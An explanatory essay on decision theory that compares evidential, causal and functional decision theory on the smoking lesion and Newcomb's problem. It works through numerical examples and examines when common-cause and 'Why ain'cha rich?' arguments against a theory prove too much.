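# Common-cause objections to decision theories: when they prove too much and when they are real counterexamples

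## The smoking lesion, Newcomb's problem and the common-cause objection

A decision theory is a rule that picks out the rational act from those available, given what an agent believes and wants. Rival theories agree when an act is correlated only with its effects, so philosophers argue about them using invented cases in which the act is also correlated with something else. Often the correlation is due to a common cause, a factor that makes two things correlated by influencing both, although neither causes the other. For example, a gene might give its carriers a taste for some harmless pleasure and also make them ill. A theory that tells people to give up the pleasure then seems to face a counterexample.

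The device is easy to use, perhaps too easy. A critic can also suppose that the gene makes people both adopt a certain decision theory and fall ill, and the same story could be told about any theory. To judge either kind of case, we need to know how the main theories compute their answers and which two problems philosophers usually use to compare them.

### Expected utility

The theories at issue all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if she does the act:

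EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities used to calculate expected utility therefore have to vary with the act.

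But they can vary in two ways, because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should think heads somewhat more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. So "the probability of o if a" could mean the probability of o given the news that the agent did a, or it could mean the probability that o would have if she brought a about.

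### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give exact payoffs for a problem that they credit to Brian Skyrms. An agent must decide whether to smoke in an imaginary world where an arterial lesion, not smoking, causes lung cancer. The same lesion makes people love smoking. Of the people with the lesion, 99% develop the cancer, which is always fatal; of the people without it, 1% do. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, however soon she dies, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, where dollars stand for units of utility.

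Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the one with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. It reads P(o if a) as the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. In the simplest model of the case, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then:

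- smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
- refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

So the evidential agent refrains. The correlation need not be perfect. If smokers are more likely than refrainers to have the lesion by a margin d, the expected value of refraining is higher by $980,000 × d − $1,000, which is positive when d exceeds about a tenth of a percentage point.

To most people this advice sounds absurd. She gives up something she would enjoy, and her health is no better for it. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, makes the complaint exact. The important part of the graph is:

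smoking ← lesion → cancer

Two more arrows run to the agent's payoff, one from smoking and one from cancer. A thing influences whatever can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. No forward path leads from smoking to cancer. They are connected only through the lesion, which causes both, so smoking is evidence of cancer but does not influence it. The graph also shows that once the agent knows whether she has the lesion, learning that she smokes would give her no further information about cancer. Philosophers describe this by saying that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer.

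An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves those leading out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it with the operator "do". To evaluate do(smoke), the agent erases the arrow from lesion to smoking, sets smoking to "yes", and recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream. All other probabilities stay the same. The agent does this in her model of the world, but an experimenter who made randomly chosen people smoke would be carrying out the same operation physically.

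Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In Pearl's notation, P(o if a) is then P(o | do(a)). Let p be her probability that she has the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.99 − 0.98p whether or not she smokes, so smoking is better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, and a causal agent smokes. Other philosophers formulate CDT without graphs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the versions give equivalent advice when a case meets their background assumptions.

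### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has embarrassed causal decision theorists about as much as the smoking lesion has evidential ones. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has gone, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

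For the evidential agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing at one point, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) The figures match those of the smoking lesion because the two models have the same form. Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion by relabeling its parts: the disposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, the prediction of two-boxing becomes the cancer, and the empty box becomes death.

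The causal agent draws a graph in which her predisposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. Intervening on her act breaks its link to her predisposition and doesn't change what is in the box. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the probability that the box is full, so she takes both. But the predictor could follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds box B empty and gets only $1,000. Critics of CDT cite this result more than any other. Defenders of the theory usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent should not envy people whom a predictor pays for choosing badly.

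If we judge choices by their results, it is better to smoke in the first problem and take one box in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend both choices. An agent's decision procedure is the process she uses to choose, whether or not it follows a decision theory. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting the output of that procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. FDT interprets P(o if a) as P(o | do(my procedure outputs a)).

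The functional agent therefore performs the surgery at a different point in the graph, on the output of her decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from that output to her act and another to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the procedure would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum though no signal passes between them. When the functional agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as the evidential agent's, so she takes one box.

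FDT depends on having a graph with arrows for logical as well as causal dependence. Its authors consider how to derive such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. For the two cases here, they simply draw the arrows that seem right.

Applying FDT to the smoking lesion requires specifying how the lesion affects the agent's mind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, it fixes her desires. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, and she cannot tell by introspection which desires she has. Since different desires lead to different computations, the lesion also determines which of two decision functions she runs. No arrow goes from the output of either function to the cancer, because the cancer does not depend on any prediction of her act. When the function for people who like smoking evaluates the options, smoking comes out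 ahead by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that this function controls her act. The margin is smaller than in the causal agent's calculation, but the answer is the same.

| Theory | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Refrain ($990,000 against $11,000) | Take one box ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| CDT | Smoke (better by $1,000) | Take both boxes (better by $1,000) |
| FDT | Smoke (better by $1,000 × the chance of the lesion) | Take one box ($990,000 against $11,000) |

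These are the standard verdicts, but the first row holds only for plain EDT. With Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an EDT agent smokes and takes both boxes. Roughly, someone who already feels the craving learns nothing further about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this defence succeeds for the smoking lesion. However, they call the problem "badly confused", partly because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and recommend that philosophers drop it. Whether FDT is right to treat a lesion and a predictor differently is also in dispute.

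### A cause of the act and a cause of the procedure

Philosophers still use the pattern, whatever they think of that particular case. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss, August 2025) uses a version with ice cream. A gene makes its carriers very likely to choose flavour A and eventually gives them a horrible death. People without the gene very probably choose flavour B. An evidential agent should then always choose B, however much nicer A tastes, because choosing A would be strong evidence of having the gene. Pruss calls this silly, since the choice has no effect on whether one has the gene. On the causal calculation, the risk of a horrible death lowers the expected value of both flavours by the same amount, so the agent can choose by taste.

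That is the common-cause objection in its ordinary form, where the hidden factor is a cause of the act. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Some factor makes people likelier to do a certain act, and it also harms them.
2. The act contributes nothing to the harm, and the agent would benefit from doing it.
3. The theory under attack tells her not to do it, because of the harm.
4. Refraining would be irrational, so the theory is wrong.

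The third step is a calculation that anyone can check. The fourth is a judgement about rationality, which a reader may reject, but it gives a definite answer to a definite question.

Similar cases can also be a problem for CDT. Pruss describes a variant in which the agent will taste one of two strange flavours, once in her life, and cannot tell in advance which she will like. Carriers of the gene all enjoy A and dislike B, while everyone else enjoys B and dislikes A. Each pleasure counts as +1 and each displeasure as −1. She has a 3/4 chance of carrying the gene, so the causal expectation of A is 3/4 − 1/4 = +1/2 and that of B is −1/2, and CDT requires A. EDT still favours B, as a sign of not having the gene. Pruss doubts that CDT is quite right here. Picking A would give her reason to think she is a carrier, and picking B reason to think she is not, so either way she would have reason to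 be glad of her choice. He sketches a third theory, on which an option is permissible if CDT would permit it after she updates on having chosen it. This theory permits both flavours, though he admits that in some cases it would permit no option. Unlike in the first ice-cream case, the gene here affects how good the flavour itself will be, so evidence about the gene is also evidence about what the act would achieve.

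The other form of the objection moves the hidden factor back a step, from the act to the decision procedure. Suppose that a gene disposes its carriers to reason as causal decision theorists, and that it also gives them a fatal heart condition at fifty. Causal reasoners will then die younger than other people, on average, and a critic might hold this against causal decision theory. Side by side, the two structures look like this:

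- cause of the act: act ← factor → harm
- cause of the procedure: act ← procedure ← factor → harm

The second version has no canonical statement, so its general form has to be reconstructed: some factor both makes people reason by theory T and harms them, so people who reason by T suffer more harm, and therefore T is a bad theory.

In the ordinary form, the harm is correlated with one of the options, and the theories disagree about whether that is a reason to avoid the option. In the procedure form, the harm is correlated with following a particular decision theory. The causal decision theorist with the bad heart has it whether or not she smokes, and whichever ice cream she orders, so the story need not contain any choice that her theory gets wrong. The critic can point to the mortality rate among the theory's followers, but to conclude that the theory is at fault, he must also assume that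 a theory is worse if its followers fare worse, even when following it doesn't cause them to fare worse. On its face, that assumption is much harder to defend than the judgement that refusing a harmless pleasure is irrational.

A critic can avoid needing that premise by making the adoption of the theory itself the choice. The question is then whether someone who has not yet settled on a theory should become a causal decision theorist, given how early causal decision theorists die. The gene is now a cause of the act being evaluated, as in the ordinary form of the objection. An evidential agent would treat adopting CDT as bad news and decline, while a causal agent would ignore the correlation. So if the case counts against any theory, it counts against the one the agent uses to decide whether to adopt CDT.

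Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the lesion falls between the two forms. Their lesion causes the decision procedure in the sense that it selects a decision function, but both functions follow FDT and differ only in the desires they act on. A gene said to "change how people decide" may change what they want or the rule they use to pursue it. Its carriers hold a different decision theory from everyone else only if it changes the rule.

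### Fully general counterarguments and proving too much

A critic can substitute any theory for T in the reconstruction. An argument that works equally well against any position, and so gives no reason to reject one in particular, is called a fully general counterargument. The phrase seems to come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", which a later discussion thread, *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, dates to 4 April 2007. Yudkowsky recalls telling an acquaintance about research on how clever people argue their way out of unwelcome evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without identifying any flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky uses the phrase for this tactic in passing, capitalised and without a definition, so others may have used it before him.

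The LessWrong community's glossary later defined the term. *Fully general counterargument* applies it to an argument that can discount any conclusion the arguer dislikes, and warns that someone who has one can avoid ever updating on new evidence. *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, a follow-up to the 2007 post, adds that someone can have one without knowing it. With genes and lesions, that seems more likely than knowing it. Someone who imagines a misfortune for a rival theory's followers can sincerely believe that she has learned something about the theory.

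An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of a believer who argues that nobody can be an atheist, since nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. If the same premises and steps lead to both conclusions, and the second is false, then a premise or step is wrong and the argument doesn't support the first conclusion either. A fully general counterargument is a special case of proving too much, since it would refute every position on the question, including the arguer's own.

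Alexander likes the charge because it can quickly dispose of a long argument without anyone having to find the mistaken step. One of his readers, Oscar Cunningham, pointed out that the charge shows there is a flaw but not where it is. Another commenter, Gilbert, objected that the charge always relies on an analogy, so nothing follows if the second argument is not really parallel to the first. Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, finds at least three different things that people may mean by the charge, and urges anyone who makes it to consider which one they mean.

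Gilbert's point matters most for the smoking lesion. To show that the lesion argument against EDT proves too much, one would need a case in which CDT also gives plainly irrational advice. Describing a gene that harms causal decision theorists isn't enough, and the smoking lesion itself is not such a case, because the causal agent smokes. The heart condition story doesn't depend on a theory giving irrational advice, so it can be told about any theory by changing the name.

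## Testing the objection on every decision theory

Putting numbers into the heart-condition story makes its fault easier to find. Call the theory under attack T and the hidden factor L. The general argument is then:

1. L makes people more likely to follow T.
2. L also causes a serious harm, which following T does nothing to cause or prevent.
3. So T's followers suffer the harm more often than other people do, and on average they fare worse.
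4. So T gives bad advice.

A critic can stipulate the first two claims, since decision theorists often argue from invented cases. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that a lesion could change the rule by which someone decides. If the harm is large, the claim about averages then follows by arithmetic. Any error in the argument must therefore be in the step from how T's followers fare to what T advises.

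### A lesion that makes people follow T

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% follow T, and of those who don't, 30% do. The cancer risks (99% with the lesion, 1% without) and the payoffs are those of the smoking lesion. For a population of 10,000, this gives:

| | Follow T | Don't follow T |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 1,800 people, 1,782 cancers | 200 people, 198 cancers |
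| Don't have it | 2,400 people, 24 cancers | 5,600 people, 56 cancers |
| Everyone | 4,200 people, 1,806 cancers (43%) | 5,800 people, 254 cancers (4.4%) |

So 43% of T's followers get cancer, compared with about 4.4% of everyone else. This difference costs each follower about $386,000 on average, which far outweighs the $1,000 from smoking.

We could fill in the table without knowing what T recommends. If T recommends smoking and everyone else refrains, T's followers average $571,000 and the others about $956,000. If T recommends refraining and everyone else smokes, the averages are $570,000 and about $957,000. T looks bad in both cases, and reversing its advice changes the gap by only $2,000.

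Comparing people within each row gives a different result. Carriers of the lesion get cancer 99% of the time whichever theory they follow, and non-carriers get it 1% of the time. If T recommends smoking, a carrier who follows it can expect $11,000, and a carrier who refrains can expect $10,000. A non-carrier can expect $991,000 by following T and $990,000 by refraining. T's followers therefore expect $1,000 more than the others in both groups, but far less when we pool the groups, because 43% of T's followers are carriers and only about 3% of the others are. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

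### The same story about any theory

An evidential decision theorist can tell this story with CDT as T, and a causal decision theorist can tell it with EDT as T, using the same percentages. A critic can imagine a lesion for any theory, including the correct one. The argument would then show that the correct theory gives bad advice, which is false, so the argument proves too much.

The critic could say instead that CDT gives bad advice only to people in the imagined world, where the lesion is correlated with following CDT. But in that world the rival theories may well give the same advice. An agent who knows that she follows EDT can already work out how likely she is to have the lesion. Since the lesion affects her choice only through her theory, choosing to smoke would tell her nothing more about whether she has it. So EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. If everyone follows one theory or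 the other, everyone smokes, and the followers of CDT still end up $386,000 behind. Since both theories gave the same advice, bad advice from CDT can't explain the gap.

Stories of this type can use a person who hands out rewards and penalties instead of a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These followers do badly in most situations, but very well if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she thinks follows EDT, and they accept that someone could construct a problem to doom their own FDT agents. They write that if someone punishes people for using CDT, the poor results of its users are little evidence of which theory is better for making decisions.

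In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for CDT.

### Advice and circumstances

How well someone does depends on her situation as well as her choice. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), Ian Wells argues that we can judge people's decisions by their average winnings only if their circumstances don't differ systematically. He gives an example where this inference is sound. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and each player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Over many rounds, Watson takes it for free and gains an average of $1,000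 a round, while Dudley pays and loses an average of $2,000. Both face the same odds, so only Dudley's decision to pay can explain the $3,000 difference.

The lesion is more common among T's followers, so they are worse off before they choose anything, and the critic counts this against T. If an experimenter assigned theories at random, the lesion would be equally common among followers and others, and any remaining difference in outcomes would come from T's advice.

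To avoid this mistake, an argument from bad outcomes must show that T's followers would have escaped the loss if T had recommended something else, and that they had an option that would have avoided it. In the lesion story, T's followers have the same risk of cancer whatever T recommends and whatever they do. The evidential decision theorists at Schwarz's dinner have nothing good to order, and the menu would have been no better if EDT had recommended ordering something else.

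By contrast, the ordinary smoking lesion does count as a case against EDT. The evidential agent loses $1,000 she could have had by smoking, because she follows EDT's advice to refrain. She may still argue that refraining is rational, but that argument is at least about her theory's advice. The sum is small compared with the $386,000 in the other story, but that doesn't matter because EDT's advice causes the loss.

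### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A much more respectable argument also starts from how people fare. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. So one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT.

A simple version appeals to expected return. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing returns $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000, and supposedly it is rational to choose the option with the higher expected return. Wells points out that this begs the question against CDT, because an option's expected return in this sense just is its expected utility as EDT calculates it. He thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation:

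1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

Causal decision theorists reject the explanation. Their standard reply comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, and David Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), protests that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, since "there were no millions to be had" when they chose. Schwarz points out that a one-boxer who wins a million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 was choosing between $1,000 and nothing and took the larger. Schwarz compares the argument for one-boxing to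 advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

Wells supports the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque one contains the million if and only if an observer judged that the player has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers get rich even though taking only one box costs them $1,000 each time. They are rich because of their eye colour, not their decisions. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E usually get the chance to win a million and people without it usually don't, so E seems to play the same role as blue eyes.

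*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) describes a debate in which the two-boxer comes to think that rational people are better at creating wealth in the long run, though they may not have more of it. In the lesion example, if T recommends smoking, its followers each create $1,000 by smoking but are still much poorer than other people.

### Did the two-boxers have an opportunity?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory. According to Schwarz, Ahmed accepts that two-boxing gets more money whatever the opaque box contains, but considers this irrelevant. Ahmed thinks causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that such facts matter to rationality, and that they cling to it even though people who ignore those facts consistently do better. Schwarz replies that these people do better only because they are given better options, and that practical rationality is about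 making the best of the options you have.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, answers the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity more directly. He borrows an example from the free-will debate, of a kind that Harry Frankfurt introduced. Jones is about to vote by pressing button M for McCain or button O for Obama. Black, a neurosurgeon who favours Obama, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a neural pattern that always occurs shortly before Jones decides to press M. If the pattern occurs, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It doesn't occur, Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and Black never interferes. Philosophers who use such examples typically hold that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

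Ahmed next supposes that Black would leave Jones's brain alone and instead reprogram the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can then press M, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. Ahmed then has the machine pay out money instead of recording votes. O pays $1,000 and M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 to what either button pays. Jones knows all this. The pattern doesn't occur, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

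Jones has faced a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Black acts or fails to act before Jones chooses, pressing O always pays $1,000 more than pressing M would, and everyone who presses M gets $1,000,000. If the voting machine deprived Jones of any opportunity to vote for McCain, then the paying machine deprives him of any opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000. Since he did have an opportunity to press M, Ahmed concludes that he had an opportunity to get $1,000,000, and can't excuse getting only $1,000 by denying that he had one.

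Ahmed makes clear that the conclusion is conditional, and a causal decision theorist can reject the condition. Because the pattern never occurred, Black left the paying machine alone, so a causal decision theorist will say that pressing M would have paid Jones nothing. To be consistent, he should also say that pressing M on the voting machine would have recorded a vote for McCain, and so that Jones did have the opportunity that Frankfurt's followers say he lacked. This is a problem if the theorist wants to use Frankfurt's examples in the free-will debate, but CDT doesn't require him to.

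### Is it the same mistake?

Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion story in a way that helps the one-boxers. If CDT recommended one-boxing, the predictor would foresee that its followers would take one box, and they would be rich. So the missing million depends on what CDT recommends, whereas the cancer doesn't depend on what T recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difference. Their predictor punishes people for two-boxing, however they reach that decision, and not for being rational. They add that a causal agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would never bind herself to refrain from smoking, because that wouldn't prevent cancer.

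Causal decision theorists can accept all of this and still take both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, but maintain that one-boxing itself is irrational. By the time they choose, the opaque box is either full or empty, and if it is empty, no option will produce a million. Both sides can therefore agree that the loss depends on CDT's advice, which makes "Why ain'cha rich?" a better argument than the one about the lesion. It is still not conclusive, because they disagree about whether the two-boxer had an alternative that would have avoided the loss.

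The comparison with Bluecomb is also inexact. If green-eyed people changed their theory and began taking one box, their eyes would stay green and they would get nothing. Whether E is like eye colour in this way depends on how the predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues that this matters a great deal. A predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing just by using statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories, without any futuristic technology. Neal thinks it is clearly rational to take both boxes from such a predictor. But a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as a functionalist view of the mind implies, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal argues that even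 CDT then recommends taking one box.

### Whom to compare

The dispute over what was available to the two-boxer is also about which people to compare. Schwarz would compare only people who face the same circumstances outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box. Among them, two-boxers get $1,000 more. According to Schwarz, Ahmed would compare people who have the same information when they choose, and then one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his method without begging the question, but says that Ahmed and the defenders of FDT can't justify theirs either.

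Lewis proved that Newcomb's predictor can't leave a million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, provided the agent knows this policy and trusts the predictor. This rules out the obvious way for causal decision theorists to break the deadlock by finding a problem where evidentialists end up poorer. Suppose that EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so choosing it is strong evidence that the million is there, and EDT counts it as rational after all. The same contradiction arises if EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. If EDT ranks the options equally, the predictor never leaves a million, and the extra $1,000 makes two-boxing better, so the options aren't equal.

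Lewis had hoped everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality and leave rational people poor. But he proved that one-boxers can't expect such a reward for what they themselves consider irrational, so he regretfully called the dispute a standoff. His proof applies only to rewards for particular acts. It doesn't rule out a lesion correlated with following EDT, since people with that lesion get cancer whatever they choose.

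Evidentialists can still lose money in less direct ways. In a case by Frank Arntzenius that Schwarz discusses, you can bet on the Yankees, who win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, or on the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever you hear, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet loses less. Followers of EDT therefore lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain the same amount. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. On Ahmed's view, once you know that you will win, you can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will pay more. Schwarz replies that judging bets in this way assumes EDT.

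Wells tries to answer such complaints by adding a predictor to his coin-toss game. The fair coin still decides whether the box contains the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 invoice, and the player can still take it for free or pay $3,000. Before she chooses, he predicts whether she will pay and sets a light. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he predicts that she will take the box for free, and off if the box contains the invoice and he predicts that she will pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. The player may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

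Assume that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, an evidential player expects $3,000 from paying for the box and about $2,667 from taking it for free. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking it for free. So if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays $2,000 to avoid looking, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, including the fee, so she pays not to look. A causal player looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average, which leaves the evidential player $2,000 worse off on average even though the same fair coin filled both their boxes.

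Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and claims that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also claims that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up worse off. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the players start with different evidence, because they know which theory they will follow later. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where an evidentialist expects a full box and a causal decision theorist expects an empty one. If the difference makes the comparison unfair in Wells's game, it also makes the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument unfair.

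Weatherson also gives his own case, in which the players have the same evidence when their choices differ. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, but Demon doesn't. Demon has already predicted what Chooser will say after each result. Chooser says "Up" or "Down", and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends "Up", because "Down" pays nothing. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which reveals the result to Demon and pays 44. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up", which pays only 34 on average. But a player who says "Up" after both results doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so Demon has to guess at random, and a wrong guess after heads pays Chooser 400. Followers of Gallow's theory average 127 a game, and followers of EDT average 42.

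If the prize for heads were less than 60 instead of 400, followers of EDT would average more. Yet the theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and the size of the prize for heads is irrelevant to that choice. Weatherson therefore treats the game as evidence against the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument and not against EDT. He leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can still use the argument, but he thinks evidentialists can't. An evidentialist who does badly in his game could say that after heads she never had a chance at the 400, because Demon had already foreseen what she would do, but two-boxers give the same excuse for not having the million.

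## How the common cause is supposed to produce the choice

The smoking lesion counts against EDT only if EDT really does tell the agent not to smoke. Whether it does depends on something the usual description leaves vague, namely how the lesion gets people to smoke. The ice-cream gene raises the same question. Do its carriers like flavour A more, do they believe something about it, or do their hands just reach for it? There are four possible routes from the lesion to the act:

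- through desires: lesion → craving → decision → smoking
- through beliefs: lesion → belief about smoking → decision → smoking
- by overriding the decision: lesion → smoking, whatever she decides
- through the decision rule: lesion → rule → decision → smoking

In every version, the lesion causes cancer and smoking doesn't. CDT therefore always recommends smoking, provided that the agent would enjoy it and that her decision makes some difference to whether she smokes. EDT's recommendation depends on whether smoking would give her new evidence about the lesion, which varies with how the lesion produces the choice.

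### A lesion that causes a craving

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 90% crave cigarettes, and of those who don't, 30% do. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, and among people without it, 10% do, whether or not they have the lesion. For a population of 10,000, this gives:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 1,440 | 360 |
| Craving, no lesion | 1,920 | 480 |
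| No craving, lesion | 20 | 180 |
| No craving, no lesion | 560 | 5,040 |
| Everyone | 3,940 | 6,060 |

About 37% of the smokers (1,460) have the lesion, compared with about 9% of the abstainers (540). With the usual cancer risks and payoffs, an agent who knows nothing else about herself should expect about $628,000 if she smokes and $903,000 if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining.

Suppose she notices that she craves a cigarette, which puts her in one of the first two rows. Of the 3,360 people who have the craving and smoke, 1,440 have the lesion, or about 43%. The proportion is the same among the 840 who have the craving and abstain, of whom 360 have the lesion. She can expect $571,000 if she smokes and $570,000 if she doesn't, so EDT now recommends smoking, by the same $1,000 as CDT. Noticing the craving raised her chance of having the lesion from 20% to 43%, and smoking doesn't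 raise it further. If she had noticed no craving, her chance would have been about 3.4% whether or not she smoked, and EDT would have recommended smoking if she would enjoy it anyway.

This is the tickle defence of EDT. The "tickle" is the craving she feels before she acts, and it screens off smoking from the lesion. The defence works only if the lesion has no other influence on smoking. Suppose instead that, among people with the craving, 90% of those with the lesion smoked, but only 60% of those without it. Then 53% of the smokers in this group would have the lesion, compared with 16% of the abstainers, and EDT would again recommend abstaining.

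Neal finds the tickle defence perhaps too clever. He suspects that people judge smoking to be rational because they reason causally without noticing it, and that evidentialists came up with the defence afterwards. Howard Sobel, whose later work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, similarly complains that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons. But a case is a counterexample to EDT only if EDT gives wrong advice in it, and EDT doesn't give wrong advice to an agent who feels the craving. Ahmed concludes that someone who can feel the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion case, because the case can no longer help us choose between EDT and CDT.

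### Eells's argument from beliefs and desires

Many hidden causes produce no craving. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something else that does the same job. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with Newcomb's problem. Imagine that your little finger tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice tells you nothing more about the money. Eells replaces the finger with a "metatickle", a fact about your own beliefs and desires. His argument is roughly this:

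1. A common cause can lead a rational person to do an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
2. The agent accepts this, and she knows what she believes and wants.
3. So once she has taken her beliefs and desires into account, doing the act would tell her nothing more about the common cause.
4. So EDT ranks her options as CDT does.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) supports the first premise by arguing that decision theories treat action as determined by beliefs and desires, so anything else that influences a rational choice has to do so by affecting them.

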